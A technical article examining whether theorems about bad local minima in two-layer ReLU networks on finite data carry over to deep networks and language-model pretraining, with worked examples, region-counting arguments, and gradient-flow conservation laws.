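# Whether loss-landscape theorems for two-layer networks on finite data apply to deep networks trained in practice

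## What the theorems assume and how practice differs

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower the loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the correct ones on a set of examples. The standard method, gradient descent, repeatedly computes the direction in which the loss falls fastest and takes a short step that way. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates this direction from a small random batch of examples. The loss landscape is the training loss as a function of all the trainable weights.

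The loss landscape of linear regression is convex, shaped like a single bowl, so going downhill leads to the bottom. A network with hidden layers has a non-convex landscape, with many dips and flat stretches where a method that uses only the local slope could stop. In practice, training seldom seems to stop at a poor minimum. Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2019), in *Truth or Backpropaganda?*, quote the common view that "poor local minima are rarely a problem with large networks", and add that exact guarantees for it are elusive. Early explanations relied on an analogy with the physics of disordered magnets to argue that poor minima become exponentially rare in high dimensions. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, point out that the assumptions behind this analogy remain unverified for practical networks. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026),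 in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, still see a substantial gap between theory and experiment.

Some theorems address a narrower case, a network with one hidden layer and a finite dataset. For this case, *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks Have a Favorable Loss Landscape* (Karhadkar, Murray and colleagues, 2023) proves that most regions of the landscape contain no bad local minimum once the hidden layer is moderately large. Networks trained in practice differ from this case in nearly every respect.

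### Networks that fit random labels

For *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one and trained networks as before. The Inception network still reached 100 percent accuracy on the training images, but it scored 9.78 percent on new images, about what guessing would give. A network with a single hidden layer of 512 units reached 99.34 percent on the random training labels. On the much larger ImageNet, with a million random labels from 1,000 categories, training accuracy reached 95.20 percent without any retuning. Random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor. However, the AlexNet network failed to converge on random labels when trained with weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero.

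Much of the debate that followed concerned accuracy on new images. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats the experiments as a puzzle about how a perfect fit to the training data can be harmless. Training accuracy matters more for the loss landscape. SGD came close to the lowest possible loss even though the labels had no pattern, so at this scale, whatever keeps training away from poor minima cannot depend on the labels making sense.

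Zhang and colleagues also constructed a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights that can fit any labels on n data points in d dimensions. This shows that weights with zero loss exist, but not that gradient descent finds them. The observation that training does not get stuck is firm when a network can fit its data exactly, because the lowest attainable loss is then zero and anyone can check how close training came. Otherwise, nobody knows the lowest attainable loss, and "training did not get stuck" means only that the loss reached a useful value.

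### A network small enough to compute by hand

A two-layer ReLU network with m hidden units computes

F(x) = v₁·max(0, w₁·x) + … + vₘ·max(0, wₘ·x).

Each hidden unit multiplies the input x by its own weights w and outputs the result if it is positive, and zero otherwise. The numbers v₁ to vₘ form the output head, which is frozen in the theorem setting, so training changes only the w's. For n examples with inputs xᵢ and targets yᵢ, the squared loss is L = ½ Σ (F(xᵢ) − yᵢ)².

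Suppose a two-layer network has two hidden units, a single number as input, and both head weights fixed at 1. It is trained on two examples, input 1 with target 1 and input −1 with target 2. Only w₁ and w₂ can change, so the loss landscape is a surface over a plane. A unit with a positive weight is on for input 1 and off for input −1, and a negative weight reverses this. The activation pattern records which units are on for which examples, and an activation region is the set of all weights that share a pattern. Here the regions are the four quadrants of the plane.

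| Signs of w₁, w₂ | Output at 1 | Output at −1 | Rank of Jacobian | Lowest loss in region | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +, − | w₁ | −w₂ | 2 | 0 | (1, −2) |
| −, + | w₂ | −w₁ | 2 | 0 | (−2, 1) |
| +, + | w₁ + w₂ | 0 | 1 | 2 | the line w₁ + w₂ = 1 |
| −, − | 0 | −w₁ − w₂ | 1 | ½ | the line w₁ + w₂ = −2 |

A local minimum is a point where no small change to the weights lowers the loss, and it is bad if the loss is lower elsewhere. The point (0.6, 0.4) is a bad local minimum. The outputs there are 1 and 0, the loss is 2, and no small change lowers it.

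The quadrants differ in the rank of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs on all n data points with respect to the trained weights. Where w₁ and w₂ have opposite signs, each weight controls one output, and the Jacobian has rank 2, the number of data points. Where both are positive, both weights affect the same output and neither affects the other output, so the rank is below 2. Full rank rules out bad minima because the gradient of the squared loss is the transposed Jacobian times the vector of errors F(xᵢ) − yᵢ. At a local minimum inside a region, the gradient is zero. If the Jacobian has rank n there, all the errors must be zero, so the network fits every example exactly. The argument holds at any depth, and Sun, Li and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks*, regard it as the foundation of the convergence theory for very wide networks.

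It also shows why these theorems require overparameterization (more weights than data points). If a network has fewer than n trained weights, its Jacobian cannot have rank n. The two-unit network has two weights and two examples, so it is exactly at the threshold.

A saddle point is a point where the gradient is zero but some arbitrarily small move lowers the loss. This network has none inside its quadrants, but they appear once two trained layers multiply each other. The simplest case is the loss (vw − 1)² with both v and w trainable. The gradient is zero at v = w = 0, where raising both weights together lowers the loss and moving them in opposite directions raises it.

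### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Four different statements can stand behind the remark that a network's landscape is good:

- No bad local minima exist.
- Most activation regions contain no bad local minimum.
- There are no bad valleys, meaning regions from which every path to the lowest loss must first go uphill.
- Gradient descent, from the usual kind of random start, reaches the lowest loss.

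Papers use similar terms for different properties of a loss landscape. Kamber and Parhi (2026), in *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*, call a landscape "benign" only if every local minimum is global and every saddle point has a direction of downward curvature. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, also apply the word to landscapes that only offer a path out of every poor minimum. Karhadkar and colleagues use "favorable" in their title mainly to refer to a count of regions.

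Of the four implications, only a trivial one holds without further conditions: if no bad local minima exist, no region contains one. The converse fails. If the small network has more hidden units, all with head weight 1, the only bad regions are the one where every weight is positive and the one where every weight is negative. With ten units, those are 2 of 1,024 regions, but they still contain bad minima. A count of regions also can't be converted into a count of minima, because a region free of bad minima may contain no minimum at all. Kamber and Parhi give the same warning about a related theorem with weight decay.

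A bad valley is a connected piece of the set of weights with loss at most c, for some c, that contains no global minimum. Venturi, Bandeira and Bruna (2018) observe in *Spurious Valleys in Two-layer Neural Network Optimization Landscapes* that a landscape has no bad valleys exactly when every point has a path to a global minimum along which the loss never rises. The two-unit network has such paths. One starts at (0.6, 0.4) and follows the line w₁ + w₂ = 1 to (1, 0), with the loss constant at 2, then lowers w₂ to −2 as the loss falls to zero. The same construction works from the other bad quadrant, so this landscape has bad local minima in half its regions but no bad valleys.

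The absence of bad valleys rules out only strict bad minima, where every small change to the weights raises the loss. For ReLU networks with all layers trained, it rules out nothing, because their minima are never strict. Slightly scaling up a unit's incoming weights and scaling down its outgoing weight by the same factor leaves the function, and therefore the loss, unchanged.

Conversely, a landscape can have a bad valley without a bad local minimum if the valley's floor lies at infinity, as when a curve climbs from its lowest point over a hump and then descends forever towards a height it never reaches. *Geometry and Optimization of Shallow Polynomial Networks* (Arjevani, Bruna and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this case and corrects an earlier lemma that had inferred bad minima from bad valleys. A 1995 theorem held that sufficiently wide two-layer networks with sigmoid units have no bad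 local minima. Its proof showed only that, after a tiny perturbation from any point, a strictly decreasing path leads to a global minimum. Sun and colleagues explain why this does not rule out bad local minima, and cite a counterexample from 2019. The two-unit ReLU network also has this property despite its bad minima. After a tiny perturbation off the line, the loss can decrease gently along a path towards (1, 0) and then drop to zero.

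### What gradient descent adds

A path along which the loss never increases helps only if gradient descent follows it. When the two-unit network starts at (0.3, 0.1), the loss has the same slope in both weights, so they increase together to (0.6, 0.4) and stay there at loss 2. When it starts at (0.3, −0.1), it reaches (1, −2) and zero loss. With small random starting weights, the two signs agree half the time, so half of all runs fail to reach zero loss.

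Gradient descent can fail even when a network is wide enough to have no bad valleys. Arjevani and colleagues study networks that raise w·x to a power instead of applying the ReLU. With even powers and sufficient width, these networks have no bad valleys, but gradient descent still fails from a set of starting weights with positive volume. With infinitely small steps, gradient descent keeps constant, for each unit, the squared head weight minus a fixed multiple of the squared length of the incoming weights. If that quantity starts positive, the head weight never passes through zero. If this holds for every unit and all the head weights start positive, the network never reaches a target that is negative everywhere. Furman and colleagues prove that a deeper model has no bad valleys even for targets that gradient descent cannot learn in polynomial time.

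The absence of bad local minima does not guarantee that training reaches a global minimum. A linear network with three trained layers can have the loss (xyz − 1)², whose local minima are all global. But along the points (−1/k, √k, 1/k), the loss falls towards 1 as k grows and never approaches the minimum of 0. At the origin, the first and second derivatives all vanish, so gradient descent has almost no slope to follow nearby. A typical convergence proof, as Sun and colleagues lay it out, therefore also requires every saddle point to have a direction of downward curvature. Without such a direction, escaping a saddle point can be computationally intractable in the worst case.

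Gradient descent can also succeed on a landscape that has bad minima by staying away from them. Goldblum and colleagues trained one network to a loss of 0.0061 from a default start, but the loss stayed at 1.57 from a start they had designed to be bad. The success of training in practice is therefore evidence for the fourth claim, while the landscape theorems prove versions of the other three. Connecting the theorems to that success requires an argument about where training starts and which regions it passes through.

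### The theorem setting beside a training run

Recent papers describe how language models are pretrained, that is, trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Apte (2026), in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, describes a shift since 2025 from AdamW, which rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, to Muon, which adjusts the step for a whole weight matrix at once. AdamW still trains the parameters that are not hidden-layer matrices. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) uses AdamW for the output layer, and trains with weight decay of 0.1, a cap on gradient size, and a step size that rises, holds and then falls. *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining* (2026) exempts the output layer from weight decay and draws the starting weights at random, with a spread that depends on each matrix's dimensions.

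| | Theorem setting | Language-model pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | One hidden layer | Transformer with many layers |
| Output head | Frozen, no entry zero | Trained, usually with AdamW |
| Data | n fixed examples, no more than the hidden-layer weights | Far more tokens than weights; about 600 per active weight in runs by Apte |
| Loss | Squared | Cross-entropy |
| Regularization | None | Weight decay, often 0.1 |
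| Starting weights | Any; the theorem concerns regions | Random, scaled to each matrix |
| Optimizer | None | Muon with AdamW, varying step size |

The assumptions do not matter equally. The image classifiers of 2016 easily met the requirement that weights outnumber training examples. The Inception network, for example, had about 1.6 million weights for 50,000 training images. In language-model pretraining, training examples outnumber weights, so the Jacobian cannot reach rank n and the argument fails regardless of depth.

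Cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer, may have no minimum at finite weights. When a network can fit the labels exactly, this loss approaches zero only as the weights grow without bound. AdamW and Muon apply weight decay in the update rule, and Apte notes that for such optimizers this is not equivalent to adding a penalty to the loss. Training can then settle at a point that is not a minimum of the original loss.

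A mismatch in the table does not refute a theorem, and the conclusion may still hold in practice, because a proof may need an assumption that the phenomenon does not. The useful test is to change one entry at a time and check whether the conclusion still holds and, if it doesn't, whether one of the other claims does.

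## Counting regions without bad local minima in two-layer networks

Karhadkar and colleagues study a two-layer ReLU network with d inputs, m hidden units and n training examples. They count the activation regions in which the Jacobian has rank n, rather than following gradient descent, because such a region cannot contain a bad local minimum. Their main theorem is weakest on which activation patterns can occur.

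### Full rank forces zero error

The count relies on the lemma that if the Jacobian has rank n, every error is zero wherever the gradient is zero. The gradient is the sum e₁J₁ + e₂J₂ + … + eₙJₙ, where eⱼ is the error on example j and Jⱼ is the Jacobian's row for that example. When the Jacobian has rank n, its rows are linearly independent, so the sum is zero only if every error is zero.

The proof never uses the assumption that the point is a minimum, so a full-rank region contains no saddle points either. The only property of the squared loss it uses is that the derivative with respect to an output is zero only when the output equals the target. Weight decay would add a second term to the gradient, so the errors would no longer have to be zero where the gradient is zero. The lemma also doesn't cover the boundaries between regions, where the loss has kinks.

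With a frozen head, the outputs inside a region are linear in the weights, so the loss there is convex and any minimum is the lowest point of its region. Liu (2020), in *Understanding Global Loss Landscape of One-hidden-layer ReLU Networks Part 1*, proves that for any convex loss, a minimum inside a region is still the region's lowest point when the head is trained. Such a minimum can still be bad if another region reaches a lower loss. Full rank rules this out because the region's lowest point, if it has one, then has zero loss.

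### How the activation pattern determines the rank

The activation pattern is a table A with m rows and n columns. The entry Aᵢⱼ is 1 if unit i is on for example j, and 0 if it is off. Inside the region with this pattern,

F(xⱼ) = v₁A₁ⱼ(w₁·xⱼ) + … + vₘAₘⱼ(wₘ·xⱼ).

The derivative with respect to wᵢ is vᵢAᵢⱼxⱼ. Jⱼ therefore consists of m blocks of length d. Block i equals vᵢxⱼ if unit i is on for example j, and zero otherwise. The hidden weights do not appear in Jⱼ, so the Jacobian is the same throughout the region.

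The head values do not affect the rank as long as none of them is zero. Suppose the vectors λⱼJⱼ sum to zero for some coefficients λⱼ. In block i, this means that vᵢ times the sum of λⱼAᵢⱼxⱼ is zero, and since vᵢ is not zero, the sum must be. The same coefficients therefore give a zero sum for every head without zeros, so the rank depends only on the pattern and the inputs. If vᵢ is zero, block i is zero and the unit adds nothing to the rank.

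The rank depends strongly on the activation pattern. If every unit is on for every example, all the blocks of Jⱼ are multiples of the same input xⱼ, so the rank cannot exceed d however many units the network has.

### An earlier proof that adds noise

Soudry and Carmon (2016), in *No bad local minima*, had already used the full-rank lemma to prove a result without exceptional regions. They use leaky units, which multiply their input by a small nonzero slope when off instead of outputting zero. They also multiply each unit's slope on each example by a separate random number. This noise is modelled on dropout, which randomly disturbs units during training. If n ≤ dm, then for almost every dataset and almost every draw of the noise, the Jacobian has full rank in every region, so all differentiable local minima have zero loss. The smallest width that satisfies this condition, n/d rounded up,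 is also the smallest that guarantees that a network can separate the examples into any two classes.

The proof depends on the noise because, without it, each entry of the pattern takes one of only two values, and linear dependencies are common. The noise turns the entries into arbitrary real numbers, which almost never satisfy an exact linear relation. Soudry and Carmon acknowledge that the guarantee fails without noise, for example when all the entries are equal.

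Soudry and Hoffer (2017), in *Exponentially vanishing sub-optimal local minima in multilayer neural networks*, object that the noise can be arbitrarily small, and that such noise cannot change the loss at a bad minimum by much. The theorem can then hold only because the minimum has moved to a boundary, where the lemma does not apply, or because the weights have gone to infinity, and neither helps training.

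### Random binary matrices and Theorem 5

Karhadkar and colleagues use ordinary ReLUs without noise and allow some regions to have bad local minima. Their Theorem 5 assumes that the width m is at least n/d and at least a constant times log(n/(εd)). Then, for almost every dataset, all but a fraction ε of the activation patterns have no differentiable critical point with nonzero loss. This fraction is out of all 2ⁿᵐ tables of zeros and ones.

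Choosing a table at random amounts to flipping nm fair coins. Jean Bourgain, Van Vu and Philip Wood proved that an m × m table of coin flips has linearly dependent columns with probability at most about (1/√2)ᵐ when m is large. The proof of Theorem 5 uses a slightly weaker bound, a constant times 0.72ᵐ.

The next step is to divide the n examples into at most d groups of at most m examples each, which is possible because n ≤ dm. The columns of A for one group form part of a square random matrix, so they are almost always linearly independent. Summing the failure probabilities over the groups gives the logarithmic term in the width. Each tenfold reduction in ε requires about seven more hidden units.

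To connect the columns of A to the Jacobian, the proof then uses an artificial dataset in which every example in group k has the same input, a vector with 1 in position k and 0 elsewhere. The network's outputs on examples from different groups depend on different weights, so the Jacobian rows of different groups cannot cancel each other. Rows within a group cannot cancel because the columns of A are independent. The Jacobian therefore has rank n on this dataset.

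Full rank means at least one n × n determinant is nonzero, and each determinant is a polynomial in the inputs. A polynomial that is nonzero for one dataset is nonzero for almost every dataset. Since there are finitely many patterns, almost every dataset gives full rank for all the good patterns at once. The exceptions include any dataset that contains the same input twice, because the two copies produce identical rows.

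### Patterns that no weights can produce

Many of the tables in this count correspond to no weights at all. A hidden unit without a bias (an added constant) separates the inputs by a plane through the origin and is on for the examples on one side. If the inputs are in general position, meaning that any d of them are linearly independent, the number of patterns a single unit can produce is

2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d−1)],

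where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The number of possible patterns for the whole layer is this number to the power m.

With ten examples in two dimensions, only 20 of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 conceivable on/off patterns can occur for a hidden unit, because each example switches on once and off once as the unit's weight vector turns through a full circle. With five hidden units, the smallest number for which n ≤ dm, the share of activation tables (one pattern per unit) that can occur is (20/1,024)⁵, or about 3 in a billion. A theorem that allowed exceptions for only one table in a million could therefore still exclude every table that can occur.

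Adding units does not help. Each one multiplies the bound on the exceptions by 0.72 but the share of regions that are possible by about 0.02, so the exceptions can always include every possible region. When n is twice d, exactly half of each unit's patterns are possible, so the second factor is 0.5, which is still less than 0.72. For wide networks with at least 2d examples, Theorem 5 therefore guarantees nothing about the regions that training can visit.

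In a more extreme case, there are three examples, each input is a single number, and the units have no bias. Each unit is on either for the positive inputs or for the negative ones, so the Jacobian has rank at most 2 at any width. No region that occurs has full rank, even though Theorem 5 holds and almost all tables pass its test.

### High-dimensional and one-dimensional inputs

The problem disappears when d is at least n and the inputs are in general position. The inputs are then linearly independent, every pattern is possible, and the theorem applies to actual regions. The Jacobian also has full rank exactly when every example activates at least one unit. This holds in a fraction (1 − 2⁻ᵐ)ⁿ of the regions, which is 82 percent for ten units and 200 examples.

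However, linear regression already reaches zero loss on linearly independent inputs, without a hidden layer. Soudry and Hoffer set this case aside because bad minima are not a problem there. Common image datasets also have far more images than input dimensions, so their inputs cannot be linearly independent. CIFAR-10, for example, has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each.

At the other extreme, where the input is a single number and each unit has a trained bias, Karhadkar and colleagues can list every possible activation pattern. Each unit is on for all the examples to one side of a threshold, so n examples give 2n patterns per unit. Their Theorem 10 shows that if the width is at least 2n log(n/ε), all but a fraction ε of the possible regions have a full-rank Jacobian and no bad differentiable minimum.

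The proof is a version of the coupon collector's problem, the problem of how many random draws it takes to collect every coupon in a set. For each gap between neighbouring examples, the network needs a unit whose threshold lies in that gap, and it also needs a unit that is on for all the examples. Combining the patterns of neighbouring thresholds then isolates each example, so A has rank n. These n kinds of unit are the coupons, and each unit is of any given kind with probability at least 1/(2n).

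For n = 100 and ε = 0.01, the required width is about 1,840. Each unit has an input weight and a bias, so that is almost 3,700 trained weights for 100 examples. Karhadkar and colleagues call this mild overparameterization, which is fair compared with widths that grow as a high power of n, but it is still much more than the minimum of 100 weights needed for full rank.

A related theorem covers the boundaries between regions at the same width, again for one-dimensional inputs. Its proof uses derivatives with respect to the head weights, so it does not apply to a frozen head. Counting the possible regions in a similar way remains an open problem for input dimensions between 1 and n.

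### Measuring regions by volume

Counting regions gives a tiny region the same weight as a large one, although a random start is more likely to land in the large one. Soudry and Hoffer instead measure a region by the probability that normally distributed random weights fall into it. Activation patterns that no weights can produce then have probability zero and don't affect the result.

The theorem assumes normally distributed inputs, arbitrary labels of 0 or 1, and a number of examples n that goes to infinity. The input dimension d must grow faster than √n, and the width must exceed roughly n log⁴n/d while staying below n. A minimum counts as bad if it misclassifies more than a fixed fraction of the examples. Under these assumptions, the total volume of the regions with bad minima shrinks exponentially with n, even relative to the volume of the regions that contain a perfect solution.

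The factor log⁴n limits how far the theorem applies to real datasets. For 50,000 examples, it is about 13,700. Taken literally, the formula requires more than 220,000 hidden units for the dimensions of CIFAR-10, which violates the condition that the width stay below n. The guaranteed volume of the good regions is also tiny, at e^(−2n log n). The theorem compares two volumes that may both vanish, so it does not rule out that a random start usually lands in a region with no minimum of either kind.

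Theorem 17 of Karhadkar and colleagues requires the data to be "anticoncentrated", but the inputs need not be normally distributed. If one unit's weights are drawn from a normal distribution, the examples it is on for can be recorded as a vector a of zeros and ones. The data are γ-anticoncentrated if, for every fixed nonzero vector u, the probability that u·a = 0 is at most 1 − γ, so that no linear relation between the on/off values holds too often. The three examples on a line fail this test for every positive γ because one linear relation between their on/off values always holds.

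If the data pass the test and the width is at least

(8/γ²) log(d/ε) + (2/γ)(n/d + 1),

then the Jacobian has full rank at normally distributed random weights with a probability of at least 1 − ε. The proof uses only derivatives with respect to the hidden weights, so the result also holds for a frozen head.

The width depends strongly on γ. Inputs at right angles have γ = ½, and 100 such inputs in 100 dimensions require about 300 units for ε = 0.01. If two inputs point in similar directions, almost every unit is on for both or off for both, and γ can be no larger than the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. Among any ten directions in a plane, two lie within 36 degrees of each other, so γ is at most 0.2. For the ten examples in two dimensions, the theorem therefore requires at least 1,120 units instead of five. Two images one degree apart would require a width in the hundreds of thousands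 or more. These widths are sufficient but may be much larger than necessary. Two rows of the Jacobian can be independent even if their examples always share on/off values, because the inputs themselves differ.

### Regions that contain no minimum

A region with no bad local minima may have no minima at all. Suppose all the head weights are positive and one target is negative. The outputs can never be negative, so the loss cannot reach zero. By the lemma, a full-rank region then contains no critical points, so the loss inside it decreases towards a boundary or keeps falling as the weights grow.

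The two-unit network with both head weights fixed at 1 illustrates this if the target for input 1 changes from 1 to −1 and the target for input −1 stays at 2. In the quadrant where w₁ is positive and w₂ is negative, the Jacobian has full rank, which is 2. The loss there is ½(w₁ + 1)² + ½(w₂ + 2)², which falls as w₁ approaches zero, so the quadrant contains no minimum. By symmetry, neither does the other full-rank quadrant, where the signs are reversed. The network reaches its lowest possible loss, ½, at global minima such as (−1, −1), which lies in a quadrant that fails the rank test because the Jacobian has rank 1.

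Mixed signs in the head solve this problem only if the network is wide enough. When the inputs are linearly independent, a region contains an exact fit if and only if every example has an active unit whose head weight has the same sign as the example's target. With five positive and five negative head weights and 200 examples with nonzero targets, only about 0.2 percent of the regions contain an exact fit. Yet 82 percent of the regions have full rank, so most regions contain no minimum. With twenty head weights of each sign, about 99.98 percent of the regions contain an exact fit.

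Karhadkar and colleagues prove a similar result for one-dimensional inputs in Theorem 12. It requires at least 2n log(2n/ε) positive head weights and equally many negative ones. For n = 100 and ε = 0.01, that is about 1,980 of each. All but a fraction ε of the possible regions then contain solutions with zero loss. Within such a region, these solutions form a flat set with n fewer dimensions than the weight space.

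The proof fits the examples from left to right. For each example, it uses two units that switch on just to its left, one with a positive head weight and one with a negative head weight. Adjusting these units raises or lowers the output on that example as needed without changing the outputs on examples further left. With only one sign, the network could correct the output in only one direction.

Liu (2020), in *Understanding Global Loss Landscape of One-hidden-layer ReLU Networks Part 2*, tried to check individual regions for minima, using real images. The method computes the weights that would minimize the loss if the region's activation pattern held everywhere. A linear program then tests whether any of these weights lie inside the region. If none do, the region has no minimum. Liu used 200 MNIST images of handwritten zeros and ones, and 200 grey-scale CIFAR-10 images of airplanes and automobiles.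 The networks had ten hidden units, and Liu drew random weights at several bias settings.

The test found minima only in regions where the bias turned off every unit for every image. In those regions the loss is constant, so every point is a bad local minimum. Liu concludes that bad minima are absent almost everywhere once some units are active.

This conclusion is doubtful. The labels were +1 and −1, but the linear program, as the paper describes it, appears to impose the inequalities for positive head weights on every unit. A network with only positive head weights cannot output −1. With head weights of both signs, any region where every unit is on for every example contains a minimum, because one unit can carry the best linear fit plus a large constant and the other units can subtract it. This minimum can be bad if no linear function fits the data. Yet the paper reports no minima for overlapping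 clusters of normally distributed data at a setting where all the units were on.

### Rank and training error in experiments

For inputs of moderate dimension, the evidence comes mainly from experiments. Karhadkar and colleagues drew random inputs and starting weights and computed the rank of the Jacobian, with 100 trials for each combination of n, d and m. Random weights always produce possible patterns, so these measurements avoid the weakness of Theorem 5. With d fixed at 1, 2, 3 or 5, the width needed for full rank grew roughly in proportion to n, and more slowly for larger d. When d was a fixed multiple of n, between a quarter and two, the required width stayed about constant as n grew. Both results match the n/d term in the theorem, although the theorem does not prove them for possible regions.

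They also tested whether random regions contain a solution with zero loss, using networks whose head weights alternated between 1 and −1. For one-dimensional inputs, the required width was close to the n log n in Theorem 12. It depended on the labels, and more regions contained an exact fit when the data lay on a parabola than when the labels were random. In two and five dimensions, where no such theorem exists, most of the sampled regions contained a global minimum.

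For real data, they used MNIST, with 784 numbers per image. They measured how often the Jacobian had full rank at a random start, and separately how often gradient descent brought the cross-entropy loss below 0.01 within 1,000 passes through the data. They report that the results are consistent with the required width growing linearly with the number of images. The training runs used a different loss from the theorem, and finding that training succeeds at similar widths to those that give full rank does not prove that full rank caused the success.

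Soudry and Hoffer trained networks with almost exactly as many weights as examples, without the extra factor of log⁴n. They divided the classes of each dataset into two groups and trained with squared loss:

| Dataset | Examples | Input dimension | Hidden units | Training images misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 70,000 | 784 | 89 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 3,072 | 16 | 0% |
| ImageNet, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels | 1,280,000 | 12,288 | 105 | 0.1% |

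An image counts as correct here if the output falls on the right side of ½, which is easier than reaching zero loss. Still, these networks are far narrower than any of the volume theorems require. In runs on random data, the squared loss fell to between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻³¹. The inputs to the hidden units stayed clearly away from zero, so training ended inside a region, where the lemma applies, rather than on a boundary.

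Soudry and Carmon measured the rank of the matrix in their proof, using networks with ordinary ReLUs, no noise, and width equal to the input dimension. In the runs they plotted, the matrix always had full rank once the square of the width reached the number of examples. In smaller networks, with about 20 units or fewer, it sometimes did not.

The rank at a random start is weaker evidence, because gradient descent soon leaves the region where it begins. In Liu's trials, it left the starting region every time unless all the units were off. The regions also shrink as the dataset grows. For a single unit on MNIST, their average diameter fell from 2.69 with 200 images to 0.37 with 2,000. Training on a large dataset therefore passes through many regions, and the weights it reaches are no longer the random draws that Theorem 17 assumes.

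## Training the output head instead of freezing it

The region counts above assume a frozen output head, but in practice the head is almost always trained. For a two-layer ReLU network with a single output, training the head leaves the bad local minima where they were, as long as no head weight is zero. The main difference is that a head weight can now change sign, and the starting weights determine whether this can happen under gradient descent.

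### Rank and bad minima with a trained head

Training the head adds one column to the Jacobian for each hidden unit. The column for unit i contains the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to vᵢ, which are the unit's outputs max(0, wᵢ·xⱼ). Adding columns cannot lower a matrix's rank, so if the Jacobian has full rank in a region when the head is frozen, it still has full rank there when the head is trained, wherever the head weights are nonzero.

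In a two-layer ReLU network, training the output head adds m columns to the Jacobian, one for each hidden unit. These columns don't raise the rank if every output weight vᵢ is nonzero. When unit i is on for example j, the new column's entry is wᵢ·xⱼ and the old columns' entries are vᵢxⱼ. When the unit is off, all of these entries are zero. The new column is therefore a combination of the unit's old columns, with coefficients wᵢ/vᵢ. Full rank on n examples of dimension d still requires at least n/d hidden units.

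The bad minima also stay the same, because v·max(0, w·x) depends only on the sign of v and the product |v|w. A small change to a nonzero v has the same effect as a small rescaling of w, which was already possible with a frozen head. For example, the two-unit network from the first section keeps its bad minimum at (0.6, 0.4), because no small change to its four weights can turn either unit on for input −1.

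New critical points can appear where a head weight is zero. Suppose a single unit with hidden weights w and head weight v receives the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), with targets 1 and −1. If both hidden weights are positive, the Jacobian has rank 2 for every nonzero v. At v = 0 and w = (1, 1), the rank is 1 and the gradient is zero, but the loss is 1. This point is a saddle because the loss falls if v and the first hidden weight increase, and the second hidden weight decreases, all by the same small amount.

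The same holds in every region that has full rank for nonzero head weights. If a critical point in such a region has nonzero errors, some unit has a zero head weight, and moving that unit's hidden and head weights together can reduce the errors. The region counts therefore still rule out bad local minima when the head is trained, but no longer rule out saddle points.

Training the head helps at the boundaries between regions, where the full-rank lemma does not apply. An example's hidden features are the outputs of the m hidden units. If the features of the n examples are linearly independent, fitting the head alone is a linear regression that reaches zero error. The loss has no kinks in the head weights, so a point with linearly independent features cannot be a bad local minimum, even on a boundary. This argument requires at least as many hidden units as examples. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training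 images, so it would need 50,000 units, whereas 17 are enough for the hidden weights to outnumber the images.

### A quantity that gradient flow conserves

With two positive head weights, the two-unit network could not fit the targets −1 and 2. With a trained head, v₁ = −1 and w₁ = 1 fit the first example, and v₂ = 1 and w₂ = −2 fit the second. To reach this solution from a positive v₁, training has to move v₁ through zero.

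Whether it can do so depends on a symmetry. Multiplying a unit's hidden weights w by a positive number α and dividing its head weight v by α leaves the loss L unchanged. The derivative of the loss with respect to α is therefore zero, which at α = 1 gives

w·∇L(w) − v·∂L/∂v = 0,

where ∇L(w) is the gradient with respect to the hidden weights. Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, so each weight changes at a rate equal to minus its derivative. The squared head weight minus the squared length of the hidden weights, q = v² − |w|², then changes at the rate

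dq/dt = −2v·∂L/∂v + 2w·∇L(w) = 0.

Each unit therefore keeps its own value of q throughout training. As in the polynomial networks of Arjevani and colleagues, a head weight v with positive q never changes sign, because v² cannot fall below q. If q is negative, v can pass through zero.

Suppose the first unit starts with v₁ = 0.3 and w₁ = 1, so q = −0.91. The head weight v₁ falls through zero, and training ends near v₁ = −0.80 and w₁ = 1.25, where the unit fits its target of −1. If the unit starts with v₁ = 1 and w₁ = 0.3, the network initially computes the same function, but q = 0.91, so v₁ stays positive and the hidden weight w₁ shrinks to zero. If the other head weight also stays positive, the loss cannot fall below ½.

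The derivation holds for any data and any loss that depends on the weights only through the outputs. But a symmetry does not always produce a conserved quantity. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) gives the example of a two-layer linear network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, which has four independent symmetries but only three independent conserved quantities. At every point in weight space, a symmetry gives a direction along which the loss stays constant. The symmetry yields a conserved quantity only if these directions are the gradient of some function. For the scaling of a ReLU unit, that function is −q/2.

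### Parts of weight space that gradient flow cannot reach

Since each q is constant, gradient flow stays on a surface that the starting weights determine. *Topological obstruction to the training of shallow ReLU neural networks* (Nurisso, Leroy and Vaccarino, 2024) counts the separate pieces of this surface. In a network with one output and at least two inputs, k units with positive q divide it into 2ᵏ pieces, one for each combination of signs of their head weights. Swapping two hidden units doesn't change the function the network computes, so pieces with the same number of positive signs contain the same functions. There are therefore k + 1 kinds of piece. With ten such units, the 1,024 pieces are of 11 kinds.

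With several outputs and at least two inputs, the surface is connected, because each unit's outgoing weights form a vector that can rotate around zero instead of passing through it. A classifier with ten outputs therefore does not have this obstruction.

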